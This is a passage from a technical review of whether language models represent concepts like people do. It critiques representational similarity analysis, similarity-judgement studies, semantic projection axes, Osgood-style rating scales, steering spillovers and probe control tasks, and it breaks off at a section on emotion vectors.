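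If few features are present at a time, one can in principle recover them from the compressed activity. Longon and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders, and the soft matching scores rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for the networks with 8 units, which shared few features. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that, in larger models, features from sparse autoencoders usually align better across models than the activations they come from. A low score on raw activations is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks human-like concepts. Comparing latents may give a better estimate, but only if the autoencoder has found the model's features.

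### When different features get a high score

RSA can also err in the other direction, making networks look more alike than they are. Suppose two networks both represent how animal-like an object is, but one also represents danger and the other also represents colour. If the three properties are uncorrelated and the shared one has three times the standard deviation of the others, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a score of 3⁴/(3⁴ + 1), or 0.99, when identical networks would score 1.

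*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this problem in small networks trained on known tasks. Networks that have learned the same two tasks should resemble each other more than networks that share one or none, but the RSA scores didn't reliably show this, because some features dominated the representations. A feature that contributes little to similarity can still be very important. Fodor and Lepore observe that a landscape with a tiger may be quite similar to one without, and that much of cognition consists of responding differently to similar situations. So a model could match human similarities almost perfectly and still have no direction for danger.

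A network's RSA score can change even when the function it computes stays the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studied linear networks with several layers, whose weights can change without changing what they compute. In networks without further constraints, the RSA score fluctuated unpredictably as the weights moved between equivalent solutions. The score stayed constant only when constraints forced a unique table of similarities, and two different constraints could still produce different tables for the same function.

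Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that systems can rely on completely different features and still have highly correlated similarities if those features occur together in the chosen stimuli. Suppose a researcher uses photographs of wolves and bears in forests and of teapots and sofas in living rooms. One system responds only to whether the object is an animal, and the other only to whether the background is green. Both systems group the wolves with the bears and the teapots with the sofas, so RSA gives a perfect score.

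Soft matching would give a perfect score too, because the "animal" unit and the "green" unit respond identically to every photograph. No measure computed from these responses alone can tell the two systems apart, even one that depends on the axes. The researcher needs different photographs, such as a wolf in a living room and a teapot in a forest.

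## Studies that compare similarity judgements with model geometry

Researchers compare a model's similarities with people's either by asking the model to judge the same items that people judged or by computing similarities from its activations. Both kinds of study mainly provide evidence about the similarity claim, which is that things people find alike lie close together in the model, but only the second measures the model's geometry directly.

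### One structure or several

In 2023, Suresh and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same three tasks that people had done with 30 tools and reptiles. It listed each item's features, chose which of two items was more similar to a third, and rated the similarity of pairs on a seven-point scale. They then asked it whether each item had each of the 580 features it had listed, which took 17,400 yes-or-no questions. The table gives the share of the variation in human distances between items that GPT-3's distances explained.

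| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human triplets | Human pair ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pair ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

For people, any two tasks shared at least 72% of the variation. GPT-3's pair ratings explained less than half of the variation in its feature lists and triplets. Suresh and colleagues suggested that people use the same conceptual core in every task, and that language models may lack one because a transformer computes each word's meaning from the surrounding text.

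But most of the incoherence comes from the task that used a rating scale. GPT-3's feature lists and triplets shared 72% of the variation, as much as the two least similar human tasks did. GPT-3 may have been bad at using the scale, and in that case the result is weak evidence about its concepts.

A system could also get a high score just by separating tools from reptiles. Suppose people rate pairs from the same category 5 out of 7 on average and mixed pairs 2, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. Category membership alone would then explain 69% of the variation in these ratings. GPT-3's triplets separated the two categories, but within each category they gave a very different arrangement from the human one. The study therefore supports the similarity claim for GPT-3's answers at the level of broad categories, but gives little support for it within those categories.

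### Which models answer like people

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 open models on 128 of the THINGS objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was most similar to a third. From the answers, the researchers placed the objects in a space with 30 dimensions, enough to capture over 95% of the variation in the human embedding. They then shifted, scaled and rotated the model's space to fit the human one as closely as possible. The score is

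R² = 1 − (remaining squared error) / (total variation in the human space)

The best model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scored 0.49, and the worst, GPT-J-6B, scored 0.03. It is hard to tell how far 0.49 falls short without a score for how well one group of people would match another.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, predicted the score best. It added about 0.13 after controlling for the other design choices. In Gemma 3 27B the score rose much more, from 0.14 to 0.46. Wider layers and a longer maximum input also predicted higher scores. Larger models scored higher on average, but size did not improve the prediction once the analysis included these other properties. The abstract also lists larger attention heads among the strongest predictors, but their effect was not significant in the joint analysis. The results for 213 emotion words were similar.

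Models that do better on standard benchmarks don't always give more human-like answers. GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open models that do much worse on those benchmarks, while fastText, a set of fixed word vectors far smaller than any of the language models, did surprisingly well. Part of the remaining gap between models and people may arise because people saw photographs, while the models were given only names, which didn't show, for example, that "bow" meant a knot. The match was weaker for words with several meanings.

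These are correlations across models that differ in many ways at once. They are also based on the models' answers, which is a problem for the result on instruction tuning. A model without such tuning may not answer the question properly, and its answers would then produce a poor embedding even if its internal geometry were very human-like. The study can therefore support the similarity claim only for behaviour. It can't support the axis claim, because the score allows any rotation.

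### Answers and activations

Linhardt and colleagues measured both answers and activations in their study of "cat", "rat" and "meow", and the two often disagreed. In the smallest Llama model (about a billion parameters), activations at the best layer matched the majority's choice 80% of the time, but written answers matched it only 48% of the time. OpenELM models almost never answered in the required format, although their activations did about as well as those of any other family. Answers improved with model size but activations did not, so small models may have a more human-like geometry than their answers suggest.

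Instruction tuning still seems to change the geometry in some model families. It raised the best-layer score of the Qwen models from about 67% to 79%, but made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the effect Studdiford and colleagues found could therefore be a real change in representation, though probably not all of it.

The human figure of 82% in this study is the average person's agreement with the majority. A model can score higher, up to 100% if it captures the majority view perfectly. A model that scores 82% predicts the majority about as well as one person does, which is a good result but leaves room for systematic errors.

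Linhardt and colleagues also tested whether the models' distances reflect how divided people are. At least 17 people had judged each triplet. If 15 of 20 people choose one option, their agreement is (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5. For the model, the researchers divided the smaller of the two cosine distances to the anchor by the larger and subtracted the result from 1. Distances of 0.3 and 0.6 also give 0.5, a fairly clear preference, while distances of 0.58 and 0.6 give 0.03. Across triplets, the correlation between the human and model numbers was below 0.4 for every model, whatever its size. Noise must explain some of this weakness, since 17 answers give only a rough idea of how divided people are. Still, the result suggests that a model's geometry can usually predict which option people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it, so it supports the similarity claim more for the order of similarities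 than for their sizes.

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found a related gap. The models' judgements of sentences matched people's fairly well when compared directly, but the match was much weaker under RSA, which compares how the sentences relate to each other. The RSA match was also weaker than the match between people.

Results from activations also depend on how researchers extract the activations. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that the choice of layer, how the model splits words into tokens, and how researchers represent a category can each materially change the similarities. Linhardt and colleagues' best-layer scores are slightly inflated because they chose the layer using the same triplets they used to calculate the scores.

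### Concepts inferred from descriptions

Because a single word can be ambiguous, Xu, Zhang and colleagues had models work out concepts from definitions in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025). They showed Llama 3 70B, a model without instruction tuning, a list of descriptions, each followed by the matching word, and then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples, the model gave the exact word 89% of the time. The researchers took the model's internal state just before it answered as its representation of the concept.

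They compared these representations with human judgements on two datasets. On SimLex-999, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for fastText. On the THINGS triplets, the odd one out predicted from the representations matched people's choices 52.4% of the time, which is 56% of the way from chance to the noise ceiling. The embedding that Hebart and colleagues fitted to human choices gets 87–90% of the way.

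The model did worst when people seemed to choose by colour or texture. Xu and colleagues also tried to predict each dimension of the human embedding from the model's representations, and again the largest gaps were in colour, followed by texture and shape. These results are more informative than an overall score because they show which human dimensions a linear readout can't recover well. However, people chose among photographs and could see the colours, while the model had only a definition that might not mention colour.

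The representations also predicted how people rate things on particular features, such as the speed of animals. Across 52 category-feature pairs, the median correlation was 0.82, though it was close to zero for some, such as the age of clothing. These results support the readout claim for many features. They also support the similarity claim, though the evidence from categories is less certain. The representations sorted THINGS objects into human categories with 91% accuracy, but dictionary definitions often reveal the category. For example, the THINGS definition of a badger includes the phrase "burrowing mammal".

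Xu and colleagues found that the similarities hardly depended on which examples came before the description. With 24 examples, the table of similarities correlated at 0.97 with the one from 120 examples. This looks like the stable core that Suresh and colleagues thought language models might lack, but the two findings don't conflict, because Xu and colleagues changed only the examples, whereas Suresh and colleagues changed the task. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that models may not use these representations when they write ordinary text, so the study can't support the use claim.

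### The concreteness confound

A model may score highly by telling tools from reptiles, so researchers need to find out how much of its agreement with people comes from such coarse distinctions. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) tested this for concreteness, which separates words like "table" from words like "justice".

Forty students between them judged every possible triplet of 40 German nouns, 9,880 in all, picking the odd one out each time. Each student judged 247 triplets. Any two words appeared together in 38 triplets, and their similarity was the share of these in which the student picked the third word as the odd one out. Nobody mentioned concreteness during this task. Afterwards, the same students rated each word's concreteness from 1 to 9.

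The models were fastText, word2vec and German versions of BERT (in two sizes) and GPT-2. All are old by now, and for BERT and GPT-2 the researchers used only the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has processed any context. They compared each model's cosine distances with the students' odd-one-out choices, and with a second table that contained only the differences in rated concreteness:

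| Model | Correlation with odd-one-out choices | Correlation with concreteness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| fastText | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| BERT large | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The students' choices correlated at 0.53 with differences in concreteness after the analysis controlled for word frequency, length and spelling. People therefore seem to use concreteness to compare words even when nobody asks them to.

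The main experiment removed concreteness from the models. Using about 700 to 800 words, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts a word's vector x from its concreteness z:

x ≈ a + zb

They then subtracted the prediction from the vector of each of the 40 nouns, which removed the part of the word's position that its concreteness rating predicts, and repeated the comparison with people. The vector b is in effect a supplied direction for concreteness.

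Removing concreteness lowered the correlation with people in every model, by 20.6% on average. The largest drop was 26%, for word2vec, which would take its correlation from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, length or spelling never lowered a correlation by more than 7.6%. Removing pleasantness, emotional arousal or imageability (how easily a word evokes a mental image) also had less effect than removing concreteness. The result for imageability is odd, because it correlated at 0.93 with concreteness for these words, so the study doesn't really show which of the two is responsible.

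Concreteness thus accounted for about a fifth of the agreement, which is a lot for a single attribute and far more than any other except possibly imageability. About four-fifths of the correlation remained, although the abstract's statement that concreteness "substantially" drives the alignment could leave the impression that it accounts for most of it.

The share could easily differ for other words. The researchers took all 40 nouns from the cluster of related words in which concreteness varied most, and deliberately included eight very concrete and eight very abstract ones. This gave concreteness an unusually good chance to matter. On the other hand, the subtraction relied on computer-generated ratings, which correlated at 0.86 with the students' ratings, and it could remove only linear effects, so some concreteness probably remained in the vectors.

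The study supports the similarity claim for these word vectors and shows how much of the match with people's judgements depends on one attribute. It also provides some of the evidence the axis claim needs, since people appear to treat concreteness as a dimension without prompting. But the researchers supplied the direction b themselves and didn't test whether it is one of the models' own axes. The same method would be a useful control for a concept like danger. If removing a "living or man-made" direction eliminated most of a model's agreement with people about which things are similarly dangerous, the original score would be poor evidence that the model represents danger as people do.

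### Different units for different categories

Every comparison so far has given all of a model's coordinates the same weight for every item. But people may attend to different properties when they compare animals than when they compare furniture, as Nosofsky's attention weights allow. *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models* (Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson, 2025) tested this with VGG-19, an image classifier, and six sets of 120 photographs. People had rated the similarity of pairs within each set from 0 to 10.

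In a procedure called pruning, the researchers left out each of the 4,096 units in the network's penultimate layer in turn and recorded how much the RSA correlation with the human ratings fell. They then added the units back one by one, starting with the most useful, and kept the set that gave the highest correlation.

| Photographs | R² with all units | R² after pruning | Units kept |
|---|---|---|---|
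| Animals | 0.34 | 0.60 | 869 |
| Transportation | 0.29 | 0.48 | 743 |
| Fruits | 0.08 | 0.19 | 626 |
| Furniture | 0.07 | 0.19 | 703 |
| Vegetables | 0.10 | 0.22 | 543 |
| Mixed | 0.19 | 0.49 | 928 |

Part of these gains arises because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the units and to score them. Their earlier work suggests that the gains are not just overfitting, since pruning raised R² for animals from 0.61 to 0.75 on held-out data.

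The sets of units for different categories had little in common. Only one unit was in all five sets for specific categories, and about 1,500 were in none. Bavaresco and colleagues measured the overlap of two sets U and V with the Dice coefficient, 2|U∩V|/(|U| + |V|), which is 1 for identical sets. They report values of 0.13 to 0.28 for the specific categories and argue that these exceed the 0.04 to 0.1 expected by chance.

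That estimate of chance seems too low. Random sets of 869 and 743 units out of 4,096 would share about 158 units, for a Dice coefficient of 0.20. The observed value for animals and transportation was 0.19. The same calculation gives 0.14 to 0.20 for all pairs of specific categories, so most of the overlaps are about what chance would produce. The clear exception is fruits and vegetables, with 0.28 where chance would give 0.14. If anything, this correction strengthens the main conclusion, because it means the units useful for one category are hardly more likely than other units to be useful for a different one.

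Noise in the selection could also produce chance-level overlap, but a second experiment makes this unlikely. The researchers split each category's pairs into similar and dissimilar groups, then randomly halved each group. The units selected using the two halves of the similar pairs were much the same, with Dice coefficients of about 0.6 to 0.7. Those selected using similar and dissimilar pairs overlapped less, with coefficients of 0.21 to 0.37. People may compare a gorilla with a zebra by overall body shape, but with another primate by face or hair. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) adds a context image to the odd-one-out task, so that the relevant properties can change from one choice to the next.

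Pruning supports a more flexible version of the similarity claim, that for each category some subset of a model's units has human-like similarities. Unlike RSA on a whole layer, pruning depends on the axes, because it keeps or drops individual units. It could provide evidence for the axis claim if researchers rotated the 4,096 coordinates at random and found that pruning then helped less. Without that control, the gains might only come from having many coordinates to choose from. Bavaresco and colleagues warn against matching the selected units to psychological features one by one. For example, a unit that responds to grass might survive pruning only because animals often stand on grass.

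### Steering towards size or kind

People can change how they compare things when asked. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, tested whether steering can make a model do the same. They asked people to compare 46 round objects, some plants and some artefacts, by either kind or size. Kind and size always favoured different answers. For instance, an orange is more like a watermelon in kind but more like a tennis ball in size.

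The researchers tried to get two Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, to compare the objects in the same two ways. The simplest method was to state the respect in the prompt, with or without 15 worked examples. Three other methods changed the model's activations at the last token:

- a task vector, which is the activation from a prompt with 15 examples and no instruction, copied into a new prompt
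- a difference of means between prompts about size and prompts about kind
- a sparse autoencoder latent, chosen because it was the most active on the training prompts (in the smaller model only)

They scored each method on accuracy and human likeness. Accuracy is how often the model gave the correct answer for the requested respect. Human likeness is the squared Procrustes correlation between two-dimensional maps of the objects, one made from the model's answers and one from people's.

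When the prompt did not say in which respect to compare items, the model's map matched the human map for kind moderately well (0.50) but hardly matched the one for size (0.02). Stating the respect in the prompt was the most effective way to move the model's answers towards it. The three methods that changed activations were consistently less accurate.

A method's accuracy was often a poor guide to its human likeness. In the larger model, the difference of means and the task vector were about equally accurate, but their maps scored 0.44 and 0.10 for human likeness. No method matched people well, especially for size, even though some prompts produced quite accurate answers about size. Studdiford and colleagues suggest that people can't fully ignore kind when they judge size, whereas a model with the right prompt can. A model that used size alone would arrange the objects in a line from smallest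 to largest, while plants in the human map would still be somewhat closer to other plants. If this explanation is right, the model is less human-like because it is better than people at ignoring kind, as the task requires, and people treat size and kind as partly integral in this task.

This is the only study here that bears directly on the use claim. It gives the claim little support, but its negative result is also limited evidence against it. The difference of means separates two instructions, so it may represent "compare by size" without being the axis along which the model orders objects by size, such as a pea below a pumpkin. The most active latent may respond mainly to the prompt's format. A stronger test would first find a direction that orders the objects by size, then check whether strengthening it changes the model's choices on the same triplets where people choose differently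 when asked to consider size.

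## Studies that compare directions with human ratings of words

Researchers also test directions one at a time, because a good match on overall similarity doesn't show that a model has a direction for a particular concept, such as danger. They have people rate words on a single scale, such as safe to dangerous, and check whether the words fall in the same order along the model's direction.

### Semantic projection

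Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, took three words for each end of a scale. For danger these were "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" at one end and "safe", "harmless" and "calm" at the other. Subtracting each safe word's vector from each dangerous word's vector gives nine differences, and their average is the axis d. A word with the vector a then gets the score

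a·d / |d|

which is its position along the axis.

Suppose an invented space has two coordinates, and the axis is defined by one word for each end, with "dangerous" at (4, 3) and "safe" at (1, −1). The axis is the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If "alligator" is at (2, 3), its score is (2 × 3 + 3 × 4)/5 = 3.6. "Dolphin", at (5, −1), scores (5 × 3 − 1 × 4)/5 = 2.2, so the axis correctly ranks alligators as more dangerous. Projecting both animals onto the vector for "dangerous" alone would give each of them 3.4. The dolphin's score there is high because of its first coordinate, which might reflect how often a word appears in writing about risk of any kind. Subtracting "safe" removes some of what the two opposites have in common.

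The subtraction matters just as much with real vectors. Grand and colleagues tested GloVe on 52 combinations of a category, such as animals or cities, with a feature, such as danger or cost. About 25 people rated the words in each combination. The median correlation between the axis scores and the average ratings was 0.47, but using only one end of the scale lowered it to 0.06. All the words in a test came from the same category, so GloVe couldn't score well merely by separating animals from tools, as GPT-3 could in Suresh and colleagues' study.

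The results ranged from 0.94 for the gender of first names to −0.15 for the cost of cities. Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared word vectors with surveys on 17 social dimensions and also found a much better match for gender than for some other dimensions, such as race. English marks gender with pronouns, which probably makes it unusually easy to learn from text.

*Semantic Projection*, the 2018 version of Grand, Blank and colleagues' paper, gives a higher figure for their result, 0.61, than the published version, where the corrected median was 0.52. Both versions divide each correlation by a measure of how well the raters agreed. In 2018 this was the correlation between one rater and the average of the others, typically 0.76. In the published version it was the correlation between the averages of two halves of the group, typically 0.94. The published figure is fairer, because Grand and colleagues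 compared GloVe with average ratings, which are much more reliable than individual ratings. The textbook correction, which divides by the square root of the reliability, would give about 0.48.

### Osgood's semantic differential

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues had people rate words on scales between two opposites, such as good–bad, soft–hard and fast–slow, a technique they called the semantic differential. The scales were highly redundant. For example, people who rate a word as kind also tend to rate it as good and soft.

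Osgood used factor analysis to look for a few numbers per word that together reproduce the word's ratings on all the scales. Three numbers did this surprisingly well: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later studies found similar factors in about 30 language communities. Research on emotion uses the related dimensions of valence and arousal.

Because people's ratings on different scales overlap, researchers can test for relationships they did not build in. For example, they can test whether a model's soft–hard and kind–cruel axes are as close together as expected from people's ratings on the two scales.

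The same redundancy makes a match on a single scale less informative. Suppose people's ratings of kindness correlate at 0.8 with their ratings of goodness, and a model's kind–cruel axis correlates at 0.7 with the goodness ratings but captures nothing specific to kindness. The axis would still correlate at about 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7) with the kindness ratings.

### Token embeddings

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared language models with a modern version of Osgood's survey. In the survey, 1,750 Americans rated 360 words, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. For the models, the researchers used the embedding matrix, which holds each token's vector before any layer has processed it. This limited them to 301 words that were single tokens. They kept 28 scales and built an axis for each from ten pairs of antonyms.

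In three Gemma 3 models, the correlations between a word's position on an axis and its human rating ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the cosine between two axes also correlated with the correlation between the same two scales in the survey, at 0.76 across all pairs of scales.

This is the study's best evidence, but it depends on the antonym lists not overlapping. If the vectors for different antonym pairs were otherwise unrelated, a single pair shared by both lists of ten would give the two axes a cosine of 0.1. Many of the larger cosines in the study were between 0.1 and 0.3. Much of the agreement could also come from evaluation, because any two scales that each have a clear good end will tend to correlate in the survey and align in the model.

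Kozlowski and colleagues then whitened the vectors, a transformation that Kiho Park and colleagues had proposed to settle which inner product to use. Whitening reduced the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the overlap between axes reflects real associations, which whitening partly removes. That may be right, but whitening also stretches the directions in which the vectors vary least, so that they count as much as the others. If those directions are mostly noise, the correlation would fall even if the overlap didn't reflect real associations. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that whitening brings a model's geometry closer to the structure of human ratings.

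The principal components of the words' positions on the 28 axes partly matched Osgood's factors of evaluation, potency and activity. Three components accounted for 40–55% of the variance, compared with 11% if the scales were unrelated. The first clearly matched evaluation, and the third roughly matched activity. The second ran from blank and bland to colourful and savoury, which Kozlowski and colleagues describe as vibrancy rather than potency.

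### Hidden states

A token's initial vector is the same in every sentence, and a model may process meaning mostly in the layers that follow. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore repeated the comparison in the residual stream, at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. They put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations. This method works for words with any number of tokens, so they could use all 360 words. They kept 32 scales.

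The correlations with human ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8, and two Qwen3 models gave similar results. The best correlations are higher than in the 2025 study, but the models, words and scales also differ, so the gap doesn't show whether embeddings or hidden states match human ratings better. The correlations also aren't directly comparable with Grand and colleagues' 0.47. Psychologists chose the 360 words in 1958 partly because ratings of them varied a lot, and differences between "army" and "peace" are easier to predict than differences between two kinds of clothing.

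The 70B model matched people slightly less well than the 3B model. Larger models do seem to match people better when researchers ask them for ratings. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, rated 766 words on ten dimensions such as animacy and causality, and the larger models came closer to the human raters. Linhardt and colleagues found a similar difference using word triplets: answers improved with model size, but activations did not. Directions in a small model may therefore be about as human-like as those in a large one, even if the small model's answers are worse.

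Kozlowski and Boutyline also applied principal component analysis to the 32 axes themselves, which avoids relying on the particular words people rated. The first three components accounted for more than 45% of the variance in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with 9% if the axes had been perpendicular.

### A shared subspace without shared axes

Kozlowski and Boutyline used these components to test whether people and models have the same main dimensions. The analysis gives each of the 32 scales a number, called a loading, for its place on each of the three human components and each of the model's three components. The first component matched closely and represented evaluation in both, while the second and third matched less well.

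Kozlowski and Boutyline's main comparison was more flexible. It used canonical correlation analysis, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) describes as finding the bases for two data sets that make their correlations as high as possible. Here it finds one weighted sum of the three human loadings and one of the three model loadings that correlate as strongly as possible across the 32 scales. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and then a third. All three correlations were high.

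Suppose, for example, that the human components are evaluation, potency and activity. The model's first component is also evaluation, but its second is potency plus activity and its third is potency minus activity. If potency and activity are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the model's second component correlates at 0.71 with each of them. Canonical correlation analysis would undo the mixing and give three perfect correlations. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) explains that invertible linear maps don't change the measure, so the analysis would also undo mixing that isn't a rotation. High canonical correlations are therefore evidence that people and the model use a similar three-dimensional subspace, but they can't support the claim that the two share the same axes.

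But the poor match between the model's and the raters' second and third components is weak evidence against the axis claim. If two components account for similar shares of the variance, a small change in the words or raters can rotate one into the other. A fair comparison would split the raters in half, analyse each half separately and see how well the second and third components match across the halves. If they also match poorly, the mismatch with the model is little reason to doubt the claim.

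Potency and activity also don't separate as neatly in human ratings as Osgood's labels suggest. In the 2025 study's survey, the passive–active and slow–fast scales had the highest loadings on the second component, but its most extreme words were "lazy" and "soft" at one end and "sword" and "army" at the other, which looks more like potency. Osgood's three factors are also only one of many possible sets of axes, since rotated factors would reproduce the ratings equally well.

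Canonical correlation analysis also exaggerates the match between the subspaces, because it fits the weights to maximize the correlation in the same data used to measure it. If the loadings were pure noise, the first canonical correlation for 32 scales and three components on each side would average about 0.45 and would exceed 0.6 about 5% of the time. A review of studies that relate brain data to behaviour, *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders*, cites a minimum of ten cases per variable and stricter recommendations of 42 or 50. This analysis has 32 cases for six variables, or about five per variable. If each side had not first been reduced to three components, every canonical correlation would have been exactly 1.

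Noise would very rarely make all three correlations high, but the study still needs a null distribution, which Kozlowski and Boutyline don't report. *A framework for interpretation and testing of sparse canonical correlations* (2023) describes the usual method, which is to shuffle one of the data sets and estimate the correlations again. Here, that would mean shuffling the names of the survey's 32 scales a few thousand times. Evaluation alone could make the first correlation high, so the second and third need particular care. *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) shows that tests of later correlations produce too many false positives if they ignore the earlier ones. The most informative test would remove evaluation from both data sets and check whether any match remains.

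### Steering one scale and moving another

Kozlowski and Boutyline also tested whether the angles between axes affect a model's answers. They asked the model whether it associated a word, such as "piano", more with "soft" or with "hard". Steering "piano" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to answer "soft". Across all pairs of scales, the size of this spillover was roughly proportional to the cosine between the two axes.

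The 2025 study found the same pattern after moving words in the embedding matrix. In the smallest Gemma model, the most closely aligned pairs of axes had spillovers of about ten percentage points. Spillovers were much smaller in Llama 3.1 70B than in the 3B model, but so were the effects of steering on the target scale. The large model is harder to steer, so its smaller spillovers don't show that it keeps the concepts further apart.

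Proportional spillover is what one would expect from almost any linear readout. Suppose the model's log-odds of answering "soft" instead of "hard" change with the word's state w roughly as g·w, for some direction g. Adding α|w|f, where f is the beautiful–ugly direction scaled to length one, changes the log-odds by

α|w| g·f = α|w||g| cos(g, f)

If g lies close to the soft–hard axis the researchers built, the spillover will be proportional to the cosine between the two supplied axes.

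The result supports part of the use claim because it indicates that the model reads softness along something close to the supplied soft–hard axis. It doesn't show that beautiful–ugly is one of the model's own axes, because by the same formula an arbitrary vector with the same cosine to g should have the same effect. Researchers could test this by steering with such vectors. Comparing the model's spillover with people's would take another experiment. People could rate, for example, the softness of "a beautiful piano" and "an ugly piano", and researchers could check whether the difference in ratings is largest for the pairs of scales on which the model's spillover is largest.

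### Controls for supplied directions

All the axes in these studies are supplied directions, so some of the agreement could come from the words that the researchers chose. In the 2025 study, the rated words included "slow" and "calm", which were also ends of scales. Even if word vectors were random, a word used in one of an axis's ten antonym pairs would have a cosine of about 0.22 with that axis, more than ten times the typical value for an unrelated word in a space with thousands of dimensions. One such word among 301 would add less than 0.1 to an otherwise zero correlation, so it can't explain the results. Researchers could still leave such words out of the comparison.

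Near-synonyms of the words that define an axis are weak tests. A high score for "rapid" on a fast–slow axis shows only that the model places synonyms close together. "Tornado" is a better test because people have to know something about tornadoes to rate their speed.

Held-out words matter even more if researchers use human ratings to build the direction. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) fitted directions to Grand and colleagues' ratings. They got a perfect fit every time, even after scrambling the ratings so that a butterfly might be rated more dangerous than a tiger. This was expected because the embeddings had 300 dimensions and most categories had 50 words or fewer.

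On held-out words, the directions fitted to ratings alone ordered 54% of pairs correctly, little better than guessing. The plain antonym axes ordered 64% correctly, and combining ratings with antonyms raised this to 80%. For animals, the combined direction also partly corrected an error in the antonym axis for size, which had placed "ant" just below "whale".

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Most of the pairs in this score match a held-out word with one used for fitting. A direction that fitted the training words perfectly and put every new word in the middle of the scale would get about three-quarters of those pairs right. Erk and Apidianaki's other measure, the squared error of the predictions, doesn't have this problem. Predicting the average rating for every word would give an error of about 1. The combined directions had an error of 0.7 in GloVe, which suggests a real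 but modest success, and about 2 in the language models BERT and RoBERTa, which is worse than that baseline. At least in GloVe, information about an attribute seems to lie partly outside the antonym axis. If an antonym axis predicts ratings poorly, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the attribute.

A second control would build false danger axes from the same ten antonym pairs by reversing the subtraction in a random half of them. For example, "dangerous" minus "safe" might be averaged with "harmless" minus "deadly", so the differences would no longer share a meaning. Repeating this many times shows how strongly axes made from the same words correlate with danger ratings by chance. If the 360 words were independent and varied equally in all directions, a random axis would have a correlation above 0.1 or below -0.1 only about 5% of the time. But activations vary mainly along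 a few directions, and evaluation may be one of them, so chance correlations could be much larger. This check matters most for the weakest correlations in Kozlowski and Boutyline's study, which are about 0.3.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the best-known control for trained probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising which word has which label. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its high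 accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). A researcher who picks the layer with the most accurate danger probe might be picking the layer where words are easiest to memorise.

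Control tasks remain a standard baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends them. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels measure only the probe's own ability to memorise. Activations usually reveal which word the model has just read, and the probe needs only that word to look up its random label.

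For ratings of single words, Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a random label, adds little to a test on held-out words. The control works only when the same words appear in both the training and the test sentences. If every test word is new, no probe can predict the random labels better than chance.

A more useful control here would be to shuffle labels only among items that share a possible confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a state taken from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. The probes trained on the real labels still did clearly better than those trained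 on shuffled ones.

One could adapt this method to danger by grouping words that people rate as equally good or bad and shuffling the danger ratings within each group. The shuffled ratings would keep most of the link between danger and badness but lose everything else about danger. If a model's "dangerous" axis predicted the real ratings of new words no better than the shuffled ones, it would represent how good or bad words are, not danger specifically.

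## Emotion vectors and the psychology of affect

Emotion is a good place to test the axis claim because psychologists have proposed a theory of what the axes are, people have rated many emotion words on them, and several groups have extracted emotion directions from language models. One group repeated another's method step by step.

### What theories of emotion predict

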